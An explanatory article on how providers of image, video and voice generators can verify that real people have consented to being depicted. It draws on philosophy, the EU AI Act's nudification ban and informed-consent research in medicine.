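# Consent Verification for Generative Systems That Depict Real People

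## What consent verification has to establish

Consent verification means checking that a real person has agreed to appear in a picture, video or voice recording made by a generative system. These systems are trained on very large collections of existing images, clips or speech, and they produce new media on request, usually from a written instruction called a prompt. Their output can pass for a real recording. In *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*, Sharma (2026) describes making a video double with Google's Gemini app and expects that most acquaintances would not notice the difference. OpenAI acknowledges in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety document for an image model, that without safeguards the model's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people.

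A depiction has three parties. The depicted person is the real, identifiable person whose face, body or voice appears in the output. The requester asks the system for that output and is often someone else. The provider is the company or project that runs or releases the system. A photographer and a subject had to be in the same place, and professional photographers came to rely on the model release, a signed form in which the subject permits the use of the pictures. With a generative system, the requester may never have met the depicted person, who may not know that anyone has asked for the depiction. How much the provider can find out about that person's wishes depends on how their likeness entered the system.

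### Four routes to a depiction

The most orderly route is enrolment, in which a person records their own face or voice and gives permission for its use. In Google's version, as Sharma experienced it, the user turns their head from side to side in front of a phone camera and reads out random numbers, and the app then produces an avatar with their face and voice. The user must be at least 18, and the account owner must be physically present. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* prohibits other people, and even pictures of faces, in the background. It also states that Google may use the recordings to verify that a real person is giving permission for an avatar of themselves.

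A requester can also upload a photo or a recording of somebody. In November 2026 Google added this option to Vids, its video editor, alongside the longer enrolment. Mehta (2026), in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*, lists the steps: the user uploads a single photo, the tool enhances it, and the avatar speaks with one of the stock voices. None of these steps checks whether the uploader is the person in the photo, though Google could run a check that users don't see. The sample may also come from photos the requester already has. According to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, Google's image model can draw on a user's photo library to depict people close to them. The user has to give Google access to the library, but that is not the same as the relatives in the pictures giving their permission.

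A generative model can depict some people from a name in the prompt, without a sample. This works when the training data included enough captioned pictures of a person for the model to connect the name with the face. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many pictures that takes in three versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, and scored how closely the generated faces matched the real ones. They then sorted the people by their number of training pictures and looked for the point where the scores jumped. The lowest estimate was 234 pictures, for politicians in the two older versions, and the highest was 527, for celebrities in the newest. These are thresholds for groups of people in models from 2022, so they can't settle whether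 a model can depict a particular person. Counts can also miss pictures captioned with another spelling of a name. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be recognisable from only 172 pictures, until the researchers found another 12,177 under the spelling Thandie.

With only a name, a model can therefore depict mainly famous people. This would change if the model could fetch pictures of any named person from the web while generating an image. Google's Nano Banana 2 image model already fetches reference pictures of churches, bridges and butterfly species, but The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models* reports that the search does not work for people.

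The remaining route is to add the person to a model after its original training. Someone with a set of photos can fine-tune an openly released model, which means continuing its training on those photos until a label in the prompt produces that face. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, name the two common techniques as DreamBooth, which came from Google, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores the change as a small add-on to the model. Users trade customised models on sites such as Civitai, where one of the tags is "Celebrity". Fine-tuning also needs fewer photos than it once did, and *HyperDreamBooth*, cited in *StyleYourSmile* (2025), needs only one. Anyone who downloads an add-on trained on a person can depict them without having a photo of them, and the provider of the original model may not know.

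Whichever route it takes, a generated likeness or voice that people can recognise as a particular real person is a digital replica.

### Reference samples and embeddings

Enrolment and uploading both give the system a sample of the person, and the same process converts that sample into numbers that steer the generator.

A diffusion model, the common type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the prompt at each step. A reference photo can be used alongside the prompt. In *MeInTime* (2026), a method for restoring damaged portraits, a face-recognition model converts each reference photo into numbers, the system averages the results, and the generator uses that average together with the text so that the picture shows the right face.

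A speech generator builds its output as a sequence of short coded sounds, predicting each one from those before it. If the sequence begins with a coded sample of somebody's voice, the generator continues in that voice. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, trained their model this way on samples of one to sixty seconds. The model runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone, and anyone can download it.

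ZONOS3-Mini also accepts a shorter description of the speaker, an embedding of 192 numbers. A face or voice embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a photo or a recording. The network is trained to give similar lists for two samples of one person and dissimilar lists for samples of different people. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where *a·b* is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

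Engineers first built voice embeddings to check who was speaking. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes how the same embeddings later let a generator copy a new voice from seconds of audio, without retraining. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) applies the technique to a model that made video with sound but gave no control over whose voice spoke. With one small added layer and brief training, the model could give the speaker any voice from a short recording.

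Recognition and copying share their tools, so a provider can also use those tools to measure whose face or voice an output resembles. The resulting scores track human judgement fairly well. In the study by Verma and colleagues, 15 people rated generated celebrity faces, and their ratings correlated at 0.85 with the automatic scores. The choice of network matters, though, since an earlier one struggled to tell apart people from certain demographic groups. Clark and colleagues scored voice recordings out of 100 for similarity to a sample of the speaker. Clones steered by embedding scored 81.2, while genuine second recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. A match can therefore show that a recording sounds like someone, but not that the person spoke in it.

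### Ana's exercise videos

Ana is an invented physiotherapist whose clinic wants exercise videos for its patients but has no time to film them, so she enrols her face and voice with a video system. She also gives a consent grant, which is a depicted person's permission together with its limits. Ana's grant allows the clinic's staff to generate videos in which she demonstrates and explains exercises, for the clinic's own patients, for as long as she works there. These limits are the scope of the grant. The provider stores the grant in machine-readable form, as a consent record, and checks the record before each generation.

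In the first month, a colleague asks for a two-minute video in which Ana shows a calf stretch to patients recovering from a sprained ankle. The grant clearly covers this. The clinic's manager asks for a paid advertisement in which Ana recommends a brand of painkiller. The grant clearly does not cover that, even though the manager is on the staff and Ana's enrolment is genuine.

Then a colleague asks for the calf-stretch video again, this time in Polish, which Ana does not speak. The system can do this. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a speech generator that carries a voice into other languages from an untranscribed sample. The exercise, the patients and the purpose are the ones Ana agreed to, but she cannot check what her voice tells them. If the translation gets the number of repetitions wrong, the bad advice goes out under her face and professional name, and Polish-speaking patients may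 book an appointment expecting to talk to her. Her grant doesn't mention language. Generating the video against her wishes would be a false allow, which means generating without a valid grant, while refusing when she would have considered the translation obviously included would be a false block. It would be sensible to ask her, but a check that can only return yes or no cannot do that.

### Four questions for every request

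Ana's case takes four questions to decide, and a generation is in order only if all four come out right.

Consent verification has to establish who is depicted. When a colleague picks Ana's avatar from a menu, the system already has this information. But an uploaded photo contains a face with no reliable label, and a typed name may belong to several people. Verification has to cover the output as well as the request, because a prompt that names nobody can still produce a likeness. Bariach and colleagues define a likeness as a depiction that identifies a person well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that person.

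Consent verification has to establish that the depicted person agreed, and the evidence has to come from that person, whatever the requester believes. A clear recording of Ana's face proves only that she was once filmed. Enrolment is useful because the recording and the agreement happen in one session, provided that Ana is there live, not in a video played to the camera.

Verification has to establish whether the agreement covers the particular output. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that consent fails here. Their example is a voice actor who permits audiobook narration and whose voice the same model could then use for hate speech or political endorsements. Since nobody can foresee everything a generator might produce, they argue, nobody can give informed consent to all of it. This is a strong argument against a single permission to use someone's data for whatever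 follows, but a weaker one against a grant that the provider applies to one output at a time. Ana does not have to foresee the painkiller advertisement to rule it out, because she only has to state a limit that excludes it. The objection still applies to cases like the Polish video, since however carefully people state limits, some requests will fall where they never thought to set one.

Verification has to establish that the agreement is still in force. If Ana leaves the clinic in March, a request for the calf-stretch video that was acceptable in February is no longer acceptable in April. She may also end or narrow her consent earlier, which is called withdrawal. Withdrawal is manageable when a person has enrolled, because there is a recording to delete, but there may be more than one. Google stores avatars for YouTube separately, so deleting the recordings in a Google Account leaves the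 YouTube ones in place. If the model learned a face in training, there is no such recording, and Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that withdrawal can have much effect without retraining the model.

### Attestation and verification

The most common check is a tick box. The requester declares that the depicted person has agreed, and the system proceeds without verifying this declaration, which is called an attestation. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tried six voice-cloning products on existing audio of one of its employees. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint alleging that Speechify still relied on little more than such a declaration.

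Suppose a former patient copies Ana's photo from the clinic's website, uploads it and ticks the consent box. The provider does not know whose face it is, because the declaration contains no name, and it has only the requester's word that Ana agreed. The requester ticks the same box whether the video shows a calf stretch or advertises a painkiller, so the provider cannot tell which uses Ana agreed to. Even an honest tick applies only to the day it was made, and the requester may use the photo again months later.

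A ticked box stating that the depicted person agreed is weak evidence of consent, even if most requesters are honest. Evidence supports a claim to the degree that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false, which here is the ratio P(tick | the person agreed) / P(tick | the person did not agree). Honest requesters tick the box, and so do nearly all dishonest ones, because ticking it is easy. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, and so is their ratio, which leaves the provider about as uncertain as before. The ratio is slightly above 1 because some people first think about permission when they read the box, and then abandon the request.

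Attestation also places responsibility on the requester and gives the provider grounds to close the account of someone who lied. It leaves room for harmless requests that no enrolment could serve, such as a video of a dead grandparent. OpenAI faced this trade-off with Sora, its video app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the company at first restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. OpenAI put tighter limits on what those uploads could become than on videos of people who had enrolled, which suggests it gave attestation less weight than enrolment.

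Verification means that the provider itself checks evidence that the depicted person agreed. These checks vary in strength. Descript, one of the products in the Consumer Reports test, required a recorded consent statement, which the testers judged easy to get around. Google's avatar enrolment requires more, and Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar on YouTube* states that only the enrolled person can use the avatar. Every request then comes from the depicted person, so the question of whether their consent covers a particular use hardly arises.

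Ana's clinic cannot work that way, because her colleagues make the requests. According to Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026), workplace administrators can manage or disable the feature, but the avatar stays in the employee's own account, so Ana would have to make every video herself. Sora's enrolled "characters" came closer to what the clinic needs. The enrolled person decided who else could use the likeness, could revoke that access at any time, and could see every video made with it, including other people's drafts. They could also set stricter rules, such as one against embarrassing situations. OpenAI's description mentions no language limit or end date, so the Polish video would have gone through, and so would anything a colleague requested after Ana had left, unless she remembered to revoke access. Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026.

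## Deciding which depictions need consent

A provider that wants to check consent must first decide which depictions need it. A check that covers too little lets people be depicted in ways they never allowed, while one that covers too much lets a mayor block a cartoon about the mayor by refusing permission. It is fairly uncontroversial that a realistic sexual video of a real woman needs her consent and that a newspaper caricature of a prime minister does not need his. Whether the cases in between need consent depends on why any depiction does. Philosophers disagree about that, mostly in arguments over deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

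### Depictions that nobody else sees

Harm to the depicted person explains why most of the clear cases need consent. A fake sexual video can lead to someone losing a job, and a fake endorsement can ruin a professional reputation. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a case without such harm. Someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from pictures she posted online, using software that guarantees she will never find out and nobody else will ever see it. Öhman expected most people to think this wrong. Yet many people also think a sexual fantasy is permissible while it stays in one's own head, as the Prindle Institute's *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma* explains, and a deepfake that never leaves its maker's computer can seem to differ from a fantasy only in the quality of its images. Öhman called this conflict the pervert's dilemma.

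Öhman looked for the difference in society at large. Deepfake pornography mostly shows women, and he argued that consuming it helps degrade them, even when each viewer acts in private. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, accepts that this explains why so much of the material is serious, but doubts that it explains the whole wrong. If the victim were a rich, straight, white man, most people would still think the maker had wronged him. On its own, Öhman's answer also gives little reason to ask for consent, because one woman's permission does not undo a harm to women in general.

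Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, begins with ordinary photographs and separates the ethics of an act from the ethics of making an image of it. A witness may testify in a British court, but nobody may photograph them doing it. Two people who agree to have sex in a rented flat have not agreed to be filmed by the owner's hidden camera. Making a sexual image therefore requires separate consent, and Benn argues that this also holds for deepfakes because the person depicted remains identifiable. She thinks defamation cannot replace consent as the test, because it requires an image that makes its subject look depraved or ridiculous, and a fake picture of a child being abused does not make the child look that way.

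Benn argues that making the image is itself wrong, so private use is no defence. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whose 2023 argument Kirkpatrick discusses, hold that everyone has a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, because people need some control over how they relate to others. Distributing a deliberately false depiction violates that right. But if nobody else sees the depiction, its maker has not tampered with anyone's social identity, so Story and Jenkins conclude that the maker may do nothing inherently wrong.

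Kirkpatrick disagrees with them about private deepfakes. He argues that everyone has an interest in being the only author of what they appear to do, and that a deepfake uses a person's face or voice as raw material for performances they never gave. He compares the maker to a trespasser, who wrongs a householder even if he damages nothing and the householder never learns of the visit. He admits that readers who see a private deepfake as an extension of fantasy may not share his intuition, and he does not claim to have an argument that would force them to.

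A provider can avoid this dispute because Öhman's case assumes that the file stays on one computer, which a provider cannot guarantee. A requester's promise to keep it there is only an attestation. For sexual depictions, the sensible rule is to require consent before generation, whatever the requester plans to do with the result. The case for that rule is weaker for other material. Bariach and colleagues separate harms that arise when somebody makes a likeness from harms that arise only when somebody distributes it. On their account, a misleading picture of a politician may do no harm on the user's own computer and severe harm once it circulates. Still, requiring consent is a small burden when a requester wants a video of a friend or colleague, whom they can usually ask, and a much larger one when the depicted person is a head of government.

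### Satire and public figures

The free-expression case against requiring consent is strongest when the person depicted has power. A minister whose permission was needed for every depiction could veto criticism, and would use that veto against the most damaging depictions. Cartoonists and impressionists have generally worked without asking permission. Kirkpatrick wants to protect this tradition, so he has to explain why a crude animated caricature of a politician is acceptable and a deepfake is not. He argues that an animator or a painter interprets the subject through their own skill, and the result is not presented as something the subject did, whereas a deepfake turns the subject's biometric data (the measurable features of a face or voice) into what passes for the subject's own performance. He classes the animator's work as depiction and the deepfake as simulation.

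This distinction is less clear inside a generative system. If a requester asks for a crude cartoon of the prime minister, the model draws it from what it learned from photographs of him, without an animator's interpretation. The process looks like simulation, but the result is plainly a cartoon. It makes more sense for a provider to go by the result, since otherwise it would have to refuse a drawing that any newspaper could print.

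Realistic satire is a harder case. Story and Jenkins's principle counts against it, because it is a deliberately false depiction that its maker wants people to see. They describe the wrong as pro tanto, which means that stronger reasons can outweigh it, and political criticism could be such a reason. But Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe an illocutionary wrong, in which a fake forces its target to speak when they would rather not, usually to deny that something happened. A convincing video of a minister taking a bribe would force him to deny it, even if its maker meant it as a joke, whereas a caricature of his face would not. For images that do harm only when viewers take them for real, such as the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, Bariach and colleagues suggest a watermark that platforms can turn into a visible warning. That would help with satire too, as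 long as the warning stays attached when people repost the video.

A provider could therefore allow realistic satire of public figures without their consent if it concerns their public conduct and viewers can see that it is satire. This exception does not cover sexual content. Rini and Cohen write about "frankenporn", which fuses parts of different women into a pliable character that cannot consent. A face swap of this sort uses images of two real people, the woman whose face it shows and the performer whose body it shows. Benn's argument concerns anyone whose images go into a deepfake, so by that argument the provider needs consent from both.

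Advertising also falls outside the exception. About half of American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Kirkpatrick cites a case in which a broadcaster televised a performer's human-cannonball act without his permission, and the US Supreme Court rejected the broadcaster's free-speech defence.

### Reconstructing real events

A news reconstruction shows a real event that no camera recorded, such as a minister's evidence to a closed hearing. If the reconstruction is accurate, it misrepresents nobody, and most of Story and Jenkins's objection no longer applies. Kirkpatrick's objection still does. He imagines a deepfake that copies, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor really performed and published. Everything in it is true and already public, but he thinks the maker still wrongs the actor. He compares the maker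 to a creditor who collects a £50 debt by forging the debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly £50.

The comparison fits a generated video in which the minister reads the transcript in his own voice. The public would learn just as much from an actor or a page of text. The replica adds only the appearance of footage, so a provider can reasonably require the minister's consent. It has no reason to require consent for plain figures that move along a street to show where a witness stood, because the figures are not anyone's likeness.

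Reporters often cover people who would never consent to being depicted. Benn notes that people may photograph police violence, although the violence itself is wrong, but applying this point to generated pictures could mislead. Unlike a photograph, a generated picture is evidence only of what somebody asked for, not of what happened. A reporter who cannot get the officer's consent can still publish the testimony, hire an actor or use a diagram.

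### When a likeness belongs to someone

Consent rules apply only if the output depicts a particular real person. Benn asks to whom that person must be identifiable. American law on child abuse images refers to a face, a likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a unique birthmark. Benn finds this test both narrow and subjective, since few birthmarks are unique and friends can recognise someone from details that mean nothing to a stranger. Bariach and colleagues' definition depends on whether viewers are left unsure, and they based it on court cases with the same difficulty. In one, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over album art that put his back tattoos on a model whose face did not show. The court left it to the jury to decide whether he was identifiable enough, so a picture without a face can be somebody's likeness.

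Bariach and colleagues also introduce indexical sufficiency, which concerns the model and not the viewer. A model is indexically sufficient for a person if it can produce their likeness from prior knowledge of them rather than by chance. Usually this means that a prompt for that person produces their likeness. A model that learned a celebrity's face in training meets this condition for that celebrity. An openly released model that never learned Ana's face doesn't meet it for her until someone fine-tunes the model on her photos. A "nudify" app, which alters an uploaded photo so that the person in it appears naked, doesn't need indexical sufficiency because the likeness comes from the photo. All three can produce the same harmful picture, so indexical sufficiency cannot determine whether Ana's consent is necessary. It does help identify where her likeness entered the system, and so who was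 in a position to check for consent: the developer who trained the model, whoever made or hosted the fine-tuned add-on, or the company that accepted the upload.

Accidental lookalikes are the hard case. Suppose the clinic asks for "a friendly physiotherapist in her thirties" and gets a face that a patient takes for his cousin's. Viewers are unsure whether it is her, so by the definition it is her likeness. But the model had no information about her, so the resemblance is a coincidence. If consent were necessary here, nobody could generate realistic people, because even a face that resembled only one person in a million would resemble about 8,000 living people, whom the clinic has no way to identify.

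Lawsuits over human lookalikes suggest a better rule. Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 over a model who resembled her and wore clothes and a hairstyle like those in one of her music videos. In Israel, a coffee company advertised with an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of its competitor Nespresso. Israel's Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness because the aim was to ridicule rather than imitate. Bariach and colleagues conclude that a resemblance gives grounds for a legal complaint when it could confuse viewers and someone intended it to. A provider therefore needs no consent for an accidental likeness when the system first makes it. Consent becomes necessary if the requester was aiming at a real person, for instance by describing a singer's hair, costume and stage set without naming her, or if the requester learns whom the picture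 resembles and then exploits the resemblance.

### The dead

A provider cannot ask a dead person for consent, and that person may never have considered the question. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compare four cases in *Beloved Afterlives*. John Vlahos, who was terminally ill, gave about a dozen hour-long interviews, which his son James used to build a chatbot that answered with his father's stories and recordings. Michael Bommer, also terminally ill, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build a voice system that also gives new answers. Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from her old messages, and no public record shows that she had agreed. In March 2024, synthetic videos circulated online in which the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and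 that he wanted the videos removed.

Vlahos and Bommer took part willingly, but Shi and DiFranzo argue that even consent as clear as theirs covers less as time passes. Bommer could not know how the models behind his voice would change, and his wife was unsure whether she would use the system at all. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore let the people a recreation affects object to it, including relatives and anyone whose messages or photos went into it. The provider would have to hear their objections, preserve the disputed material and explain its decision, but no objector could veto the recreation automatically. This procedure is fair, but it leaves a company to judge between, say, a widow and a brother who disagree. If the person recorded a refusal while alive, that should settle the matter before the company has to judge. Harbinja and colleagues, who study the law of such systems, have proposed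 an enforceable "do not bot me" clause for this purpose.

Few products come close to this standard. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 services, including 17 for dead pets. Of these, 53 relied on the uploader's word about the represented person's involvement, and another 12 did not make that involvement clear. Only 14 emphasised recordings that people make of themselves while alive. Some services may run checks that their public pages do not mention, but a relative who wants to object can see only those pages.

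If a dead person left no recorded wish, a provider could accept a close relative's permission for private remembrance and refuse public or commercial use. California has a separate statute on replicas of the dead in certain expressive works.

### Bystanders and groups

A photo of Ana at work may also show a patient on the next treatment table, and Ana's consent covers only Ana. Shi and DiFranzo likewise argue that one person's permission should not cover everyone whose photos and messages are in a family archive. Whether the provider also needs the patient's consent depends on what the system does with the photo. If it only brightens the picture, the patient stays as the camera recorded them. If it turns the photo into a video, the model has to generate the patient's movements and perhaps their speech, which creates a new depiction of them. The provider should then get the patient's consent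 as well, or replace their face before generating the video.

Nobody can consent on behalf of a group, so a photo of five colleagues requires consent from each of them. A system can also harm a group without depicting any identifiable member of it. Bariach and colleagues cite research on Stable Diffusion that put the likelihood of a sexualised depiction at 42% for women and 9% for men. No individual woman's consent could make this acceptable, so the remedy lies in training data and content rules. Öhman's argument about the degradation of women supports such rules more than it supports a consent check.

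### What the law requires

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has required consent for realistic AI depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The requirement is in Article 5(1)(ba) of the EU's AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added. The article, reprinted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or alters such images, video, audio or similar material unless the person has given "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". Each adjective is a separate condition. Because the consent must be for "that generation or manipulation", a model who agreed to a nude photo shoot has not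 thereby agreed to what a generator does with the photos.

Under Article 5(1a) of the EU's AI Act, a provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material. The provider of a general system breaks it only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers, meaning those who use a system, break it only if they use the system for that purpose, so generating a nude by accident is not a violation. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

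The European Union's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's articles, guide how these terms are read. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Collecting consent is a safeguard only for systems intended to make intimate material, which providers should distribute in a way that enables "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". An ordinary image generator can therefore comply by refusing every realistic nude of an identifiable person, without finding out who consented. A provider that wants to allow such images has to verify consent, since an attestation would hardly count as reliable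 demonstration.

The ban follows Benn's argument closely, applying to making the image even if nobody shares it. Under recital 12, a depiction is realistic if the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, however absurd the setting. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban. In recital 14, the legislators accept that the ban restricts free expression, and they defend it partly on the ground that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. The ban also exempts edits that reveal nothing more, such as a new background, and the medical use of such images when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

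Whether other depictions need consent depends largely on national law, and recital 16 leaves national remedies for image, privacy and dignity in place. In 2024, Bariach and colleagues described the United Kingdom as having no general personality right. People there can sue for passing off when someone misuses their likeness commercially, which covers fake endorsements better than humiliating videos. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the British data-protection and communications regulators also opened formal investigations over AI-generated sexualised images, such as those from Grok, the AI tool on X.

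### Coverage by type of depiction

The first two rows of this table reflect the EU ban. The others are judgements, and a provider could reasonably be stricter.

| Depiction | Consent needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude or sexual depiction of an adult | Always, from everyone whose face or body it uses | Making it without consent is already a wrong, even if nobody shares it |
| Sexual depiction of a child | Consent cannot permit it | Children cannot give this consent |
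| Advertisement or endorsement | Always | It trades on the person's name and judgement |
| Realistic video or voice of a private person | Always | The requester can usually ask, and the person answers for what they seem to say |
| Realistic satire of a public figure | Sometimes | Not if viewers can see the joke and it concerns public conduct |
| Non-sexual cartoon or caricature | Never | Nobody takes it for the person's own act |
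| News reconstruction | Sometimes | A replica needs consent, a diagram does not |
| Dead person | Sometimes | A recorded wish decides; otherwise relatives may permit private remembrance |
| Bystander in an uploaded photo | Sometimes | Only if the system invents new movement or speech for them |
| Accidental lookalike | Sometimes | Only if someone aimed at the real person or trades on the resemblance |
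| Invented person or unidentifiable crowd | Never | There is nobody to ask, and content rules deal with harm to groups |

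## What makes the consent valid

Whether Ana's click on "I agree" at the end of enrolment counts as permission depends on what she knew, whether she could have refused, and whether she was capable of deciding. Doctors and medical researchers have debated these conditions for decades, and a provider can base its standard for a consent grant on their answers.

### Authorising someone and satisfying a form

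Modern consent rules began with the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), the Code made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". In the United States, a national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, after the public learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. The commission based consent on respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

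The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argued that people use "informed consent" for two different things. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone else to carry out a proposal, substantially understands it, and is not substantially controlled by others. The second is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of an institution such as a hospital or a court. Either can exist without the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, a 19-year-old who decides after careful thought to give her injured twin a kidney, in a state where patients must be 21 to consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even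 if the patient had not.

Someone who authorises an act also does more than go along with it. They lend it their own authority and take on some responsibility for the result. Faden and Beauchamp compare some patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without permitting it. The responsibility matters for Ana, because patients will hold her responsible for the advice in the videos.

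Faden and Beauchamp suggest that one set of consent rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer genuine ones and lets through fewer that are not genuine. A provider sees only effective consent, which is a click, a signature or a recorded sentence. It could therefore follow its consent record perfectly and still commit false allows, because the person who consented had not understood what they were agreeing to or had not dared to refuse. Similarly, according to *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation*, critics call informed consent a legal fiction, because courts treat anyone who has given legally valid consent as having decided autonomously, whether or not they did.

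European data-protection law mixes the two ideas. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to recordings of Ana's face and voice. It defines consent as "any freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data ...", expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, quotes this definition in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). "Freely given" corresponds to voluntariness and "informed" to disclosure. "Specific" means that the person can accept one purpose and decline another, and "unambiguous" rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes.

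This definition covers understanding only indirectly. The EDPB asks for language that an average person would easily follow, but not for evidence that the particular person understood it. The definition also leaves out capacity, although the GDPR has a separate age rule for online services. The GDPR does require a company that relies on consent to be able to prove it. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) adds that consent to the use of sensitive data, including biometric data, requires an express statement, such as a written confirmation or a clear yes on the phone. But the GDPR governs data, and consent is only one of its six lawful grounds for processing. A company might lawfully hold Ana's recording under a contract even if she had not agreed to appear in a particular video.

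### Disclosure

The EDPB's minimum list includes who is collecting the data, why, what kind of data it is, and the right to withdraw. That might be enough for a newsletter, but Ana also needs to know that the system can make her say sentences she never spoke, who may request them, and whether she will see a video before the patients do. She should know whether viewers will learn that the video is generated, and whether the replica may do work that the clinic would otherwise pay her for.

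Faden and Beauchamp point out that disclosure is only a means to understanding. A surgeon who needs an operation can give informed consent without having the procedure explained, and an engineer who built the avatar system could enrol in it without an explanation too. Since a provider cannot tell who already understands the system, it has to explain it to everyone.

A request for consent also has to be truthful. The women in videos on the pornographic website GirlsDoPorn had signed releases, but 22 of them sued, and in January 2020 a California judge found that the operators had lied to get the signatures. They had told the women that the videos would go only on DVD to private buyers abroad, and had paid other women to pose as former models and vouch for this. The paperwork did not name the website where the company then published the videos. The judge held the releases unenforceable and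 awarded the 22 women nearly $13 million. Michael Pratt, who ran the site, later pleaded guilty to sex trafficking, and in 2025 a federal court sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

A provider that checked only the women's identities and signatures would probably have found nothing wrong with those releases, because the women were adults and had signed. The lie was about the audience, the term they cared about most, so they had agreed to something quite different from what the company did. If Ana's clinic assures her that only patients will see the videos, the provider won't know about that promise. But it can describe the actual audience to her in its own words before she agrees, which gives her a chance to notice any difference.

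### Understanding

Medical researchers have measured how well people understand what they consent to. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of trial participants or parents who had decided for them. About three-quarters knew that they could leave at any time (75.8%) and that taking part was voluntary (74.7%). While 67.0% understood the risks in general, only 54.9% could name a specific risk. Just over half understood what a placebo was for (53.3%) or that chance would decide their treatment (52.1%). None of these figures had improved over 30 years.

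The studies had between 8 and 1,789 participants, and some researchers questioned people years after the consent conversation. People questioned later were less likely to name a risk, so the figures partly measure forgetting. Guessing may also have raised some scores, since on several points people scored lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

A provider cannot use these percentages to estimate how many people understand an avatar enrolment. A video is easier to grasp than a randomised trial, but trial participants can usually question staff, and people enrolling through an app usually cannot. The pattern is more useful. Participants best understood the points that resemble ordinary life, such as being free to leave, and least understood those peculiar to trials. The part peculiar to Ana's enrolment is that one short recording can be used to produce any number of new performances.

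A related mistake is the therapeutic misconception, which *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians* traces to interviews with psychiatric patients that Appelbaum and colleagues reported in 1982. Trial participants with this misconception think the researchers are choosing the treatment that suits them personally, or expect far more benefit than the study's design could justify. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* cites interviews by Lidz and colleagues with 225 people in 44 studies. Of these, 31% were wrong about how far their treatment was tailored to them, 51% had unreasonable beliefs about the benefits, and 62% made at least one of these mistakes. They knew they had joined a study, but many misunderstood what kind of activity it was. Ana could make a similar mistake by thinking of her enrolment as a film shoot,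 where the work ends once the footage exists.

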